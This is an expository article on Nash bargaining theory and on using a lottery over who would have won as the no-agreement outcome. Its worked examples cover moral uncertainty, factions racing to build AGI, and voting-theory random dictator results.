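# Lotteries over who would have won as the no-agreement outcome in dividing future resources

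## Why the outcome of no agreement decides the bargain

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that deals with parties who could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. The usual examples are wage talks between an employer and a union, or trade between two countries. A newer application is to the long-term future, where groups with different values, or the different moral theories that one person finds plausible, might share resources that could one day include other stars. In all of these cases, the result depends on what each party would get without an agreement. Some philosophers and researchers have considered setting that fallback by a lottery in which each party wins everything with some probability.

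### The bargaining problem

The standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. The model needs a list of parties, a set of options they could agree on, and a utility function for each party, which is a number scale for that party's preferences, including those over gambles. In Nash's example, Mr. Smith knows that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac, and his utility for that prospect is halfway between his utilities for the two cars. The zero and the unit of each scale are arbitrary, so a utility of 10 for one party and 5 for another does not mean that the first is better off.

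With two parties, we can plot each option as a point on a graph, with one party's utility on each axis. The parties may also agree on a lottery between options. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema and agree to toss a coin. Such lotteries fill in the straight lines between the points. The Pareto frontier lies along the outer edge of the resulting shape and consists of the options where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Sensible parties should choose an option on the frontier, but they will disagree about which one.

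The last ingredient is the disagreement point, which lists what each party gets, measured in its own utility, if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs points out that any single party can bring about this point by refusing to agree, while every other point on the graph needs everyone's consent. In Kıbrıs's running example, a country negotiating to join the European Union has to agree with it on the tariff the country will charge on European goods in the meantime. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

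### Nash's solution

Nash's answer is to choose the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of an option and d₁ and d₂ those of the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the option, at least as good as disagreement for both, with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack each own a few small goods and have no money. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he brought. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60.

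Multiplying gains looks arbitrary at first. Nash's case for it is that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the result lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change which option wins.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out, but the chosen one and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

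The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the option with the highest product is (1, 1). No option can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that option and (1, 1), with most of the probability on (1, 1), would have a product above 1. So the set of options fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Pareto optimality and symmetry leave only (1, 1) in the larger set, and by the independence axiom, (1, 1) must also be the choice from the original set.

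The independence axiom is the one that theorists dispute. According to Kıbrıs, doubts about it led to a rival rule from Kalai and Smorodinsky, which also takes account of the most each party could hope to get. Even so, most of the work on moral theories and rival factions that bears on the lottery proposal starts from Nash.

Symmetry is the axiom to drop when the parties should not count equally. What remains is a family of weighted Nash solutions, in which each party has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and each gain carries its party's weight as an exponent:

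(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂.

A weight can stand for bargaining power, a probability of winning, or a person's degree of belief in a moral theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that when weights are used as exponents, replacing one party of weight 0.5 with two identical copies of weights 0.2 and 0.3 changes nothing, so nobody gains influence by being counted as two parties.

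### What happens when only the fallback moves

Suppose two parties divide 100 units of a resource, and each party's utility equals the number of units it receives. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. When the first party takes x units, the product of their gains is x × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 50, so they split the resource evenly.

If the first party would instead keep 60 units when the talks fail, and the second would still get nothing, the product becomes (x − 60) × (100 − x). It is zero at x = 60 and x = 100 and peaks midway between them, so the first party receives 80 units and the second 20. The resource, the preferences and the bargaining rule are unchanged.

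In general, each party receives its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total. Raising one party's fallback by one unit therefore raises its final share by half a unit. Lowering the other party's fallback by one unit has the same effect, so a party can also gain by threatening to make the other's fallback worse.

Weights divide only the surplus over the fallback. If the first party has a weight of three quarters in the second case, it receives 30 of the 40 spare units rather than 20, and the division becomes 90 to 10. But if the first party can keep all 100 units without an agreement, there is no surplus, and the second party gets nothing even with a weight of 99 percent.

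Attitudes to risk also matter, because utilities include preferences over gambles. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both get zero utility if they don't agree. With linear utilities, the Nash solution sets the tariff at one half. If the candidate's utility is the square root of the tariff, which makes the candidate more averse to risk, the tariff falls to one third, so the more cautious party gets worse terms.

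Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two ways the disagreement point shapes the outcome. It rules out every agreement that leaves some party worse off than no agreement, and it strengthens any party that stands to gain little from a deal. The disagreement point still matters when theorists model the haggling itself. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied bargainers who take turns making offers and want to settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, if the modeller has chosen the right disagreement point.

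### Candidates for the fallback when the future is at stake

In his original setting, Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so it was easy to identify the no-agreement outcome, in which both kept what they had. But when parties have rival plans for the long-term future, each may be able to take what the other wants, and several outcomes could plausibly count as "no agreement".

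The most familiar candidate for the no-agreement outcome is the status quo, in which each party keeps what it holds today. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which two great powers each control 10 units of resources now, and whichever comes to dominate would control 10,000. Present holdings barely affect the division of a prize that large. With linear utilities, even a power that holds 30 units today and a rival that holds 10 would divide the 10,000 almost equally, into 5,010 and 4,990. But a power that expects to win the race has little reason to treat the status quo as its alternative, because the status quo would not continue if the talks failed.

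A second possibility is that everyone loses, for instance in a war that destroys whatever the parties were fighting over. This fallback puts all parties in the same position and gives them a strong motive to settle. But it describes disagreement accurately only if failed talks really would end in ruin. Otherwise, a party with a nine-in-ten chance of taking everything can do better by walking away than by accepting half.

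One can also assign each party the utility of the option it likes least. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. It may not match any possible outcome, because one party's worst option may be another's favourite. It also depends awkwardly on options that nobody wants, as in their example of a grant-maker torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one counting all sentient creatures and the other only humans. The table gives each version's utilities for the four applications.

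| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease in one area | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory favours the rat experiments, yet including them when setting the no-agreement outcome changes which of the other applications is funded. With equal weights, the anti-utopia point taken over all four applications is (−50, 0), and the Nash solution is the cash transfers. If only the worst points along the Pareto frontier are used, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is the disease programme. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to prefer the version based only on the frontier.

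The remaining candidate is the realized balance of power, meaning what each party could in fact secure once the contest has been decided. Economists who study conflict often take a similar approach. Esteban and Sákovics, for example, treat the disagreement point as the result of the wasteful struggle that would follow failed talks, so changing the distribution of power in their model changes the disagreement point. This candidate is the most realistic, and also the harshest for a party that has lost.

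### The lottery proposal

Under the lottery proposal, the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no deal, is a gamble in which each party has some chance of winning outright. This gamble replaces whatever the actual balance of power would produce. Each party then compares any proposed deal with its expected utility from the gamble.

*Compromise by “multimatum” (2026)* opens with a simple example of a related lottery. Caesar and Bibulus, the two Roman consuls of 59 BC, cannot agree on a policy, and if they never do, a random draw with equal chances will choose one. Each consul therefore judges a compromise by whether he prefers it to the draw. A lottery over who would have won differs in that it picks a party instead of a policy, and the winning party then carries out its own favourite option.

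The proposal is meant to improve the position of a party that narrowly loses a contest. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each power values every tenfold increase in resources equally, then before the contest the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000, and both would prefer a wide range of deals to the contest.

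After the contest, that range is gone. The winner compares every offer with the 10,000 units it already controls, and the loser has almost nothing to offer. In Forethought's words, "the losers end up empty-handed". The loser's position is the same whether it had a 49 percent chance of winning or none. A lottery over who would have won preserves that difference, because the no-agreement outcome still depends on each side's odds before the contest.

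A lottery over who would have won removes the luck of a single contest but leaves the parties' odds unequal. A faction that had a 5 percent chance of winning still bargains from a 5 percent chance. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that such compromises inevitably give more weight to the powerful, even if this conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness.

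### Moral theories and rival factions

The proposal's first setting is one person's moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. Someone may know what a donation would achieve and still not know whether animals count as much as people. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. A bargaining approach treats each theory as if it had a representative negotiating for it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, each theory's weight is Jane's credence in it, her degree of belief between 0 and 1. A rule that maximizes expected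 moral value has to compare the units of one theory with those of another, which many philosophers think impossible. Part of the appeal of the Nash solution is that it doesn't need this comparison, because it is scale invariant.

In the second setting the parties are real. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. They race to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities or better, which would let the winner impose its values on all the space reachable from Earth. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to a faction and defeat 0, fighting on is worth 50 to each, so Tomasik uses (50, 50) as the disagreement point. A compromise that protects the animals the ecologists care about most, while removing much of the suffering,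 might be worth 60 to both.

The fallback has a different status in the two settings, although they look alike on a graph. Jane's moral theories are not going to fight, and no fact settles what they would do if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the theorist has to choose a disagreement point and judge the choice by whether the resulting advice is satisfactory. They list a lottery of this kind as one reasonable option, along with the anti-utopia point and an outside standard such as doing nothing.

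There is a fact about what would happen if the ecologists and the welfarists made no deal. Before the race is over, the lottery is a forecast of it, and the forecast can be wrong. If the ecologists' real chance of winning is 80 percent, a fallback of (50, 50) misstates what they would be giving up. Once one faction has won, even an accurate forecast no longer describes what would happen if either side refused a deal. Using the old odds as the fallback is then a choice that the winner needs a reason to make.

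## How the lottery is constructed

The possible victories and their probabilities determine each party's expected utility if the talks fail. The calculation is the same whether the probabilities forecast a real contest or a theorist chose them.

### From victories to a fallback

We start with a list of parties and give each party j a probability pⱼ, so that the probabilities add up to 1. We then find aⱼ, the option party j would choose if it alone decided. Each party rates every one of these favourites on its own utility scale, including the favourites of its rivals, and the fallback is the average of those ratings, weighted by the probabilities. For party i, the formula is

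dᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ × uᵢ(aⱼ),

where uᵢ is party i's utility and the sum runs over all the parties, including i itself. The list of these fallbacks is the random dictator point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define it for moral theories, with a person's credences as the probabilities.

In a simple example, their grant-maker is unsure whether to count all creatures or only humans. The vegan leaflets are the best option under the all-creatures theory, worth 20 under it and 0 under the humans-only theory. The cash transfers are the best option under the humans-only theory and are worth 10 under both. With equal credences, the random dictator point is therefore (15, 5). With credence 0.25 in the all-creatures theory and 0.75 in the humans-only theory, it moves to (12.5, 7.5), three quarters of the way along the straight line from the leaflets to the cash transfers. The rat experiments, which shifted one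 version of the anti-utopia point, have no effect here because they are not the best option under either theory.

Each sum uses only one party's scale, so the construction never compares units between parties. Unlike the anti-utopia point, the random dictator point is also always achievable, because the parties could draw lots.

With three parties, a party's fallback can depend more on who else might win than on its own odds of winning. Suppose settlers, who want to build human cities on as many planets as possible, join Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists as a third faction. In this invented example, each faction rates its own victory at 100 and an empty universe at 0. The settlers would find an ecologist victory tolerable because the ecologists would leave room for some cities. The welfarists would find it dreadful because it would permanently preserve the suffering of wild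 animals.

| Winner | Probability | Value to ecologists | Value to welfarists | Value to settlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecologists | 0.5 | 100 | −100 | 60 |
| Welfarists | 0.3 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Settlers | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| **Fallback** | | **58** | **−12** | **65** |

The welfarists' fallback, for instance, is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = −12, so they would accept an empty universe rather than face the lottery, even though they are more likely to win it than the settlers. The settlers have the worst odds of the three, but they can turn down any deal worth less than 65 to them because they don't much mind who wins.

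If 10 percentage points of probability move from the ecologists to the settlers, the welfarists' fallback rises from −12 to 2, although their own chance of winning stays the same.

### Costs, ruin and imaginary lotteries

The random dictator point assumes that the contest itself costs nothing. If fighting is expensive, each party's cost comes off its fallback:

dᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ × uᵢ(aⱼ) − cᵢ.

Tomasik gives the example of two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. If fighting did no harm, each seal could expect 50 cows from a fight, and neither would gain by splitting the harem instead. But if injuries are as bad for each seal as losing 10 cows, the fallback is worth only 40 cows to each, and both prefer an even split to a fight.

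The division favours the party that a fight would harm less. If two seals have equal odds of winning, but a fight would do harm worth 5 cows to one and 25 to the other, their fallbacks are 45 and 25 cows, and the Nash solution gives them 60 and 40. Harm from fighting makes sense for seals and states, but it is hard to say what it would mean for two moral theories in one person's mind.

A contest may also end with no winner, perhaps because the parties destroy what they are fighting over. This outcome needs its own probability and a value to each party, and the chances of victory add up to less than 1. Suppose the three factions face a 20 percent chance of an empty universe and their chances of winning shrink in proportion. The ecologists' fallback falls from 58 to 46.4 and the settlers' from 65 to 52. The welfarists' fallback rises from −12 to −9.6, because they prefer ruin to the average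 result of the contest. So a risk of ruin doesn't necessarily push every party towards a deal.

The lottery can be real or hypothetical. It is real in Soileau's *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008). If two players fail to agree, one is chosen at random, with equal odds, to select the outcome, so a player who refuses every offer risks letting the other decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a hypothetical lottery, which is never held, and put its expected values into the Nash formula.

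In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an imaginary parliament to which moral theories send delegates in proportion to a person's credence in each theory. The delegates bargain as if an option's chance of adoption were equal to its share of the votes, so even a small bloc has something to trade. But the parliament always adopts the option with the most votes, "unbeknownst to the delegates", which avoids the drawbacks of a random choice. Real factions, unlike imaginary delegates, would probably find this out, and a majority that knew there would be no lottery could ignore everyone else.

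### Where the probabilities come from

For moral theories, the lottery's probabilities usually come from credence in each theory. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament and suggest that, in the simplest case, each theory gets one delegate per percentage point of credence.

For rival factions, the lottery's odds would naturally come from each side's chance of victory. Tomasik expects these chances to be roughly proportional to a side's financial, political, cultural or technological resources and to its potential for growth. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could grow a great deal, so he would not want it to settle early for small concessions. The odds can therefore differ from the present balance of power, and perhaps nobody can estimate them well.

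A third source for the probabilities is the number of people on each side. If the lottery draws a person instead of a faction, each faction's probability of winning is its share of the population. The lottery can also give the parties equal chances, as in Soileau's model.

These sources can give very different probabilities. If one of two factions has a tenth of the population but most of the military power, its probability is 10 percent by headcount, 50 percent with equal chances, and might be 90 percent based on who would win.

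Another weakness of equal chances is that the result depends on how we count the parties. A faction that faces one rival can raise its chance from a half to two thirds by splitting into two organisations with the same aims. If headcounts or credences set the chances instead, the two organisations would only share the faction's original probability.

### Random dictators in voting theory

The name "random dictator" comes from voting theory. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied methods in which voters' rankings of the options determine each option's probability of adoption. His first example is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and adopt the option it ranks first.

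Under this method, every voter's best strategy is to vote honestly. A ballot has an effect only if it is drawn, and what the voter writes on it can't change the chance of that. If it is drawn, the voter gets the option at the top, so the voter should put their true favourite there. In an ordinary election, by contrast, supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning often do better by voting for the front-runner they dislike least.

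Gibbard calls a method strategy-proof if no voter can gain, in expected utility, by misreporting preferences. The hat is strategy-proof, and so is drawing two options at random and choosing between them by majority vote. But everyone might rank both of those options below a third. Gibbard shows that if we rule out such results and there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof methods are lotteries over dictators, a corollary he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. Brandt, Lederer and Romen call this the random dictatorship theorem in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. The dictators' probabilities can be unequal, so the theorem also covers lotteries weighted by credence or by strength.

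Gibbard thought such methods "grossly defective" for making community decisions. One problem is that they can rule out a compromise that every voter prefers to the lottery. Suppose two voters have equal chances of being the dictator. Each values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would prefer the compromise, but it can never win because neither ranks it first. Gibbard proves in another corollary that no strategy-proof method avoids this problem unless one voter is a dictator outright.

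These are the numbers from Tomasik's race between ecologists and welfarists, rescaled. The lottery would waste value, which is a defect in a voting method but useful in a fallback, because the parties can bargain over that value. However, the argument for honest reporting no longer holds if the parties bargain after the ballot.

### When a dictator has more than one favourite

Gibbard's voters have to rank every option without ties. Real parties may be indifferent between two favourites, and the random dictator point is then undefined if another party prefers one of them to the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note this problem and set it aside.

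An example from Newberry and Ord shows how much can depend on this. Kira is choosing her dinner and is unsure which of four moral theories is right:

- A theory that counts only human welfare, with 40 percent of her credence, permits only the pork pie.
- A theory that also counts vertebrates, with 30 percent, permits only the linguine with clams.
- A theory that counts all animals, with 10 percent, permits only the lentil curry.
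- A rule against eating pork, with 20 percent, permits both the linguine and the curry.

A permitted meal scores 1 and a forbidden one 0. Each of the first three theories ranks a single meal highest, but two meals tie for best under the no-pork rule, and the other theories' fallbacks depend on which of the two is chosen.

| How the no-pork rule chooses | Fallback of the vertebrate theory | Fallback of the all-animals theory |
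|---|---|---|
| Always linguine | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always curry | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| By tossing a coin | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| By letting another theory decide, drawn by credence | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The all-animals theory does three times as well in the second row as in the first, and the no-pork rule doesn't care either way.

Soileau's fix is to make the dictator choose whichever of its favourites is best for the other player. This works with two players, but it doesn't help Kira, because two other theories disagree about which of the tied meals is better.

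The last row of the table extends an idea in Gibbard's paper, where a "prime henchman" breaks the dictator's ties. Drawing the henchman at random too, and further henchmen in case the first is also indifferent, gives the method that voting theorists call Random Priority.

A dictator could instead choose whichever of their favourites has the most support among the others, so Kira would choose the linguine. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study a rule of this type for voters who either like or dislike each option. They find that voters do best by reporting their preferences honestly, that every like-minded group has influence in proportion to its size, and that the rule is more efficient than Random Priority.

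*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the original lottery to voters who are indifferent between some options is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. This is less of a problem for a fallback than for a voting method, since the parties expect to improve on the fallback. The harder problem is that every way of breaking a tie favours somebody, and the indifferent party has no stake in how it is broken.

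Near-ties are also a problem. If the no-pork rule favored curry very slightly, the no-agreement outcome would be well defined, but a tiny change in that preference could still triple another theory's fallback.

### The average of the ideal outcomes

Bargaining theorists have used a similar lottery as a test of fairness. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, de Clippel (2004) considers each party's ideal outcome, in which that party has all the bargaining power and the others get no more than they have to. The average of these outcomes is the midpoint. A bargaining solution satisfies midpoint domination if it always gives every party at least its utility at the midpoint. When disagreement is worth 0 to everyone, each party must get at least half of its ideal payoff with two parties, a third with three, and so on.

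Unlike the random dictator point, the midpoint depends on a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. If two parties are dividing 100 units, the first might keep 60 if the talks fail and the second nothing. Even with all the bargaining power, the second party can then get only 40, because the first would refuse to go below 60. The two ideal outcomes are (100, 0) and (60, 40), so the midpoint is (80, 20), which preserves the first party's advantage. The random dictator point ignores that advantage because a dictator doesn't need anyone's consent. With equal odds, it averages (100, 0) and (0, 100), which gives (50, 50).

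De Clippel proves that the Nash solution satisfies midpoint domination, under mild conditions on the set of options. He credits Hervé Moulin with showing in 1983 that it is the only single-valued solution that satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because the second axiom is the disputed one, de Clippel replaces it with the condition that the outcome should stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. The Nash solution is again the only one that satisfies both this condition and midpoint domination.

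Some other rules fail midpoint domination, as Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019) note in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*. The egalitarian solution, for example, gives all parties equal gains. If one party could gain up to 100 and the other up to 10, with a straight-line trade-off between them, each gets about 9, far below 50, which is half of the first party's ideal.

Midpoint domination is relevant to the lottery proposal mainly because it shows that the average of everyone's ideal outcomes is a familiar minimum in bargaining theory. When the random dictator point is the fallback, a similar minimum holds automatically, because no party has to accept less than its fallback.

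One can also apply the lottery repeatedly. De Clippel describes a rule from Howard Raiffa that treats the midpoint as a partial agreement, calculates a new midpoint from there, and continues until it reaches the Pareto frontier. Soileau does much the same, starting from the random dictator point. The two players first discard every option that is worse for either of them than the lottery. They then imagine a new lottery over the remaining options, discard again, and repeat until one point is left.

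The construction is convincing in the first round, since either player could refuse to bargain and take the lottery. It is less convincing in later rounds, because a player who walks out in the second round still faces the original lottery, in which the rival can choose any option, rather than the milder lottery over the options that remain.

### Bargaining when the fallback is unknown

A similar-sounding line of research concerns a different problem. *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) and *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) consider parties who know their options but don't yet know which disagreement point will apply. Much of this work is about how an agreement made now should relate to the agreements the parties would reach once they know which one applies.

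Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. The first party's fallback is equally likely to be 60 or 0, and the second party's is 0. If they wait to learn the first party's fallback, the Nash solution will give that party either 80 or 50 units, an average of 65. If they settle now, using the expected fallback of 30, it also gets 65. With a simple resource and linear utilities, waiting doesn't change either party's expected share.

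In the lottery proposal, the disagreement point is a gamble that the parties know about. If they know the odds and each other's utilities, they have nothing more to discover about it.

Both problems arise in a real contest, because the parties don't know beforehand which of them will be able to impose its will. Once one of them has won, that settles what would actually happen without an agreement, but the lottery proposal still bases the no-agreement outcome on each party's earlier odds of winning.

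## When the lottery leads to proportional shares

The lottery has its simplest effect when two parties want the same resource for separate purposes. Suppose each party cares only about the share it receives and values that share linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. Let the whole resource be worth 1 to each of them, and let p be the first party's probability of winning it. The first party's expected utility from the lottery is

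p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and the second party's is 1 − p. They would get the same utilities by dividing the resource and giving the first party a fraction p of it.

No other sure division is acceptable to both parties. If the first party gets x, it accepts only if x is at least p. The second party gets 1 − x and accepts only if that is at least 1 − p, so x can be at most p. Therefore x must equal p. With odds of 80 to 20, the first party would turn down 79 percent, and the second would refuse to let it have 81. The argument also works for more parties, because each party rejects any share smaller than its probability of winning, and those probabilities add up to 1.

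The random dictator point already lies on the Pareto frontier, so there is no surplus to bargain over. We therefore get this result without a bargaining rule such as the Nash product, weighted or unweighted.

For the same reason, neither party gains anything by agreeing. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with the first twice as powerful. A guaranteed split of two thirds to one third is worth as much to each of them as fighting for everything at those odds. The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas use this equivalence in their overview of research on conflict. When the parties are risk-neutral, the same model can describe either a fight that one side wins with probability p or a division in which that side gets a fraction p.

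Linear value is a less strange assumption for the resources of whole galaxies than for money, which few people value linearly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very rich people run out of ways to use wealth whose returns diminish quickly. Most of the resources would then go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, and some of those may be linear.

The argument also assumes the parties can divide the prize. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon mentions the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, where nobody could split the crown between the candidates. Fearon thinks such cases are rarer than they look, because states can add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

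### How the cost of a fight changes the split

Like Tomasik's bull seals, two states can both gain from a deal if fighting would be costly. In Fearon's model, let p be the first state's chance of winning a war, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two states' costs of war, measured in shares of the prize. Both states prefer a peaceful split to war if the first state's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. As the costs shrink to zero, this range narrows to p.

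With linear utilities, the Nash solution is the middle of the range:

p + (c₂ − c₁) / 2.

The shares are exactly proportional if both states would lose the same amount by fighting, however large that amount is, but not if one would lose more than the other.

That happens whenever fighting destroys part of the prize and the odds are unequal. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the winner of a fight gets only a fraction φ of what the parties were fighting over. The expected values of a fight are then φp and φ(1 − p), and dividing the surplus equally gives the first party

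φp + (1 − φ) / 2.

Under the Nash solution, a party with an 80 percent chance of winning a fight gets 77 percent of the prize if the fight would destroy a tenth of it, and 65 percent if it would destroy half. The likely winner bears more of the expected destruction, so it gives up more to avoid a fight. Both parties would prefer an 80–20 split to fighting, but the Nash solution gives the weaker party more than 20 percent.

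The random dictator point therefore favors the stronger party, because it leaves the costs of conflict out of the fallback. If a fight would have destroyed half the prize, leaving out that loss raises the stronger party's share from 65 to 80 percent.

Using the odds as weights would also bring the first party's share back to 80 percent. It would then receive a fraction p of the surplus instead of half, for a total of φp + (1 − φ)p = p.

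### The same split from a worst-case fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach the same split differently. They consider two moral theories that favour different options, and allow any lottery between the two options. The fallback is the anti-utopia point, where each theory's utility is the one it assigns to its worse option. The weights in the Nash product are the person's credences in the two theories, p and 1 − p.

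Because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the choice of scale, we can set each theory's favourite at 1 and the other option at 0. If λ is the probability of carrying out the first theory's favourite, the theories' utilities are λ and 1 − λ, and the quantity to maximize is

λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p).

This is largest where its logarithm, p ln λ + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ), is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

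p / λ = (1 − p) / (1 − λ),

and so λ = p. When λ is below p the left side is larger and the product is still rising, and when λ is above p the product is falling, so this is the maximum. Each theory's favourite is carried out with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory, which is the random dictator point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this result Proposition 1.

The algebra is the same if λ is a share of a budget and both theories value spending linearly. The budget is then divided in proportion to credence, which Kaczmarek and colleagues find intuitively attractive.

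Proposition 1 gives the same answer as the first derivation, but there the lottery is what the parties agree on, not what happens if the talks fail. If the talks fail in Proposition 1, both parties get their worst option. The proposition therefore does not directly support using the lottery as a fallback.

The result also depends on the worst-case fallback. Proposition 3 in the same paper covers other fallbacks when there are two options. On a graph of the two utilities, the straight line through the options has a segment where neither party does worse than the fallback. This segment may extend beyond the options or stop short of them. The Nash solution is the available point closest to the point that divides the segment in proportion to the weights.

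Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If both would get nothing when the talks fail, the agreement gives the first party 80. If the first party would also lose 100 units that it already owns, it receives 60, which is four fifths of the way from −100 to 100. If it would lose 400 units instead, the same calculation gives it none of the resource, even though it has four fifths of the weight.

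Shares can also fail to be proportional when there is a third option. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each theory assigns 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the other's favourite and 0.7 to a compromise. With the worst-case fallback and credences as weights, the compromise wins outright whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

With the lottery as the fallback and no weights, the Nash solution is the compromise with certainty only when the credence in the first theory is between 0.42 and 0.58. At 0.65, the lottery already gives the first theory an expected 0.65, and the compromise would add only 0.05. The Nash solution improves on this by giving it a five-in-six chance of the compromise and a one-in-six chance of its own favourite.

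Even so, with two parties, the worst-case fallback with weights never leaves either of them worse off than the lottery would. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities at the weighted Nash solution, with each party's worst option on the frontier at 0. Since no move towards another available option can increase the weighted product, every available pair of utilities (v₁, v₂) satisfies

p × v₁ / u₁ + (1 − p) × v₂ / u₂ ≤ 1.

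The first party's favourite option is the pair (1, 0). Substituting it gives p / u₁ ≤ 1, so u₁ is at least p. Substituting the second party's favourite likewise gives u₂ of at least 1 − p. When the weights are equal, this is the midpoint domination that de Clippel proved for the Nash solution.

### Counting the odds once, twice or not at all

The odds can therefore enter the calculation through the fallback, the weights, both or neither. With linear utilities and no costs, the first three options give the same answer. To tell them apart, suppose that the odds are 80 to 20 and each party's utility is the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the resource is worth half as much as all of it.

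Winning everything is still worth 1 and losing is still worth 0, so the lottery is worth 0.8 to the larger party and 0.2 to the smaller. The larger party would accept anything above 64 percent, because √0.64 = 0.8, and the smaller anything above 4 percent. If x is the larger party's share, the plain Nash product is

(√x − 0.8) × (√(1 − x) − 0.2).

It is 0.0233 at x = 0.80, 0.0237 at x = 0.82 and 0.0233 again at x = 0.84, so the best division gives the larger party about 82 percent. The table compares this with the other three combinations.

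| Fallback | Weights | Larger party's share, square-root utility | Larger party's share, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (0.8, 0.2) | None | About 82% | 80% |
| Zero for both | 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| Lottery (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 and 0.2 | About 90% | 80% |
| Zero for both | None | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the larger party gets exactly 80 percent because taking the square root of both shares only halves both exponents, which doesn't move the maximum. In the last row, nothing reflects the odds, so the parties split the resource evenly.

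In the third row, the odds of winning count twice. They give the larger party, which would probably win, both a stronger fallback and a larger part of the surplus. The smaller party ends up with about 10 percent of the resource, half its 20 percent chance of winning. It would still accept, because that share is worth about 0.31 to it and the lottery only 0.2.

The same thing happens under moral uncertainty if someone combines Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's credence weights with the random dictator point as the fallback.

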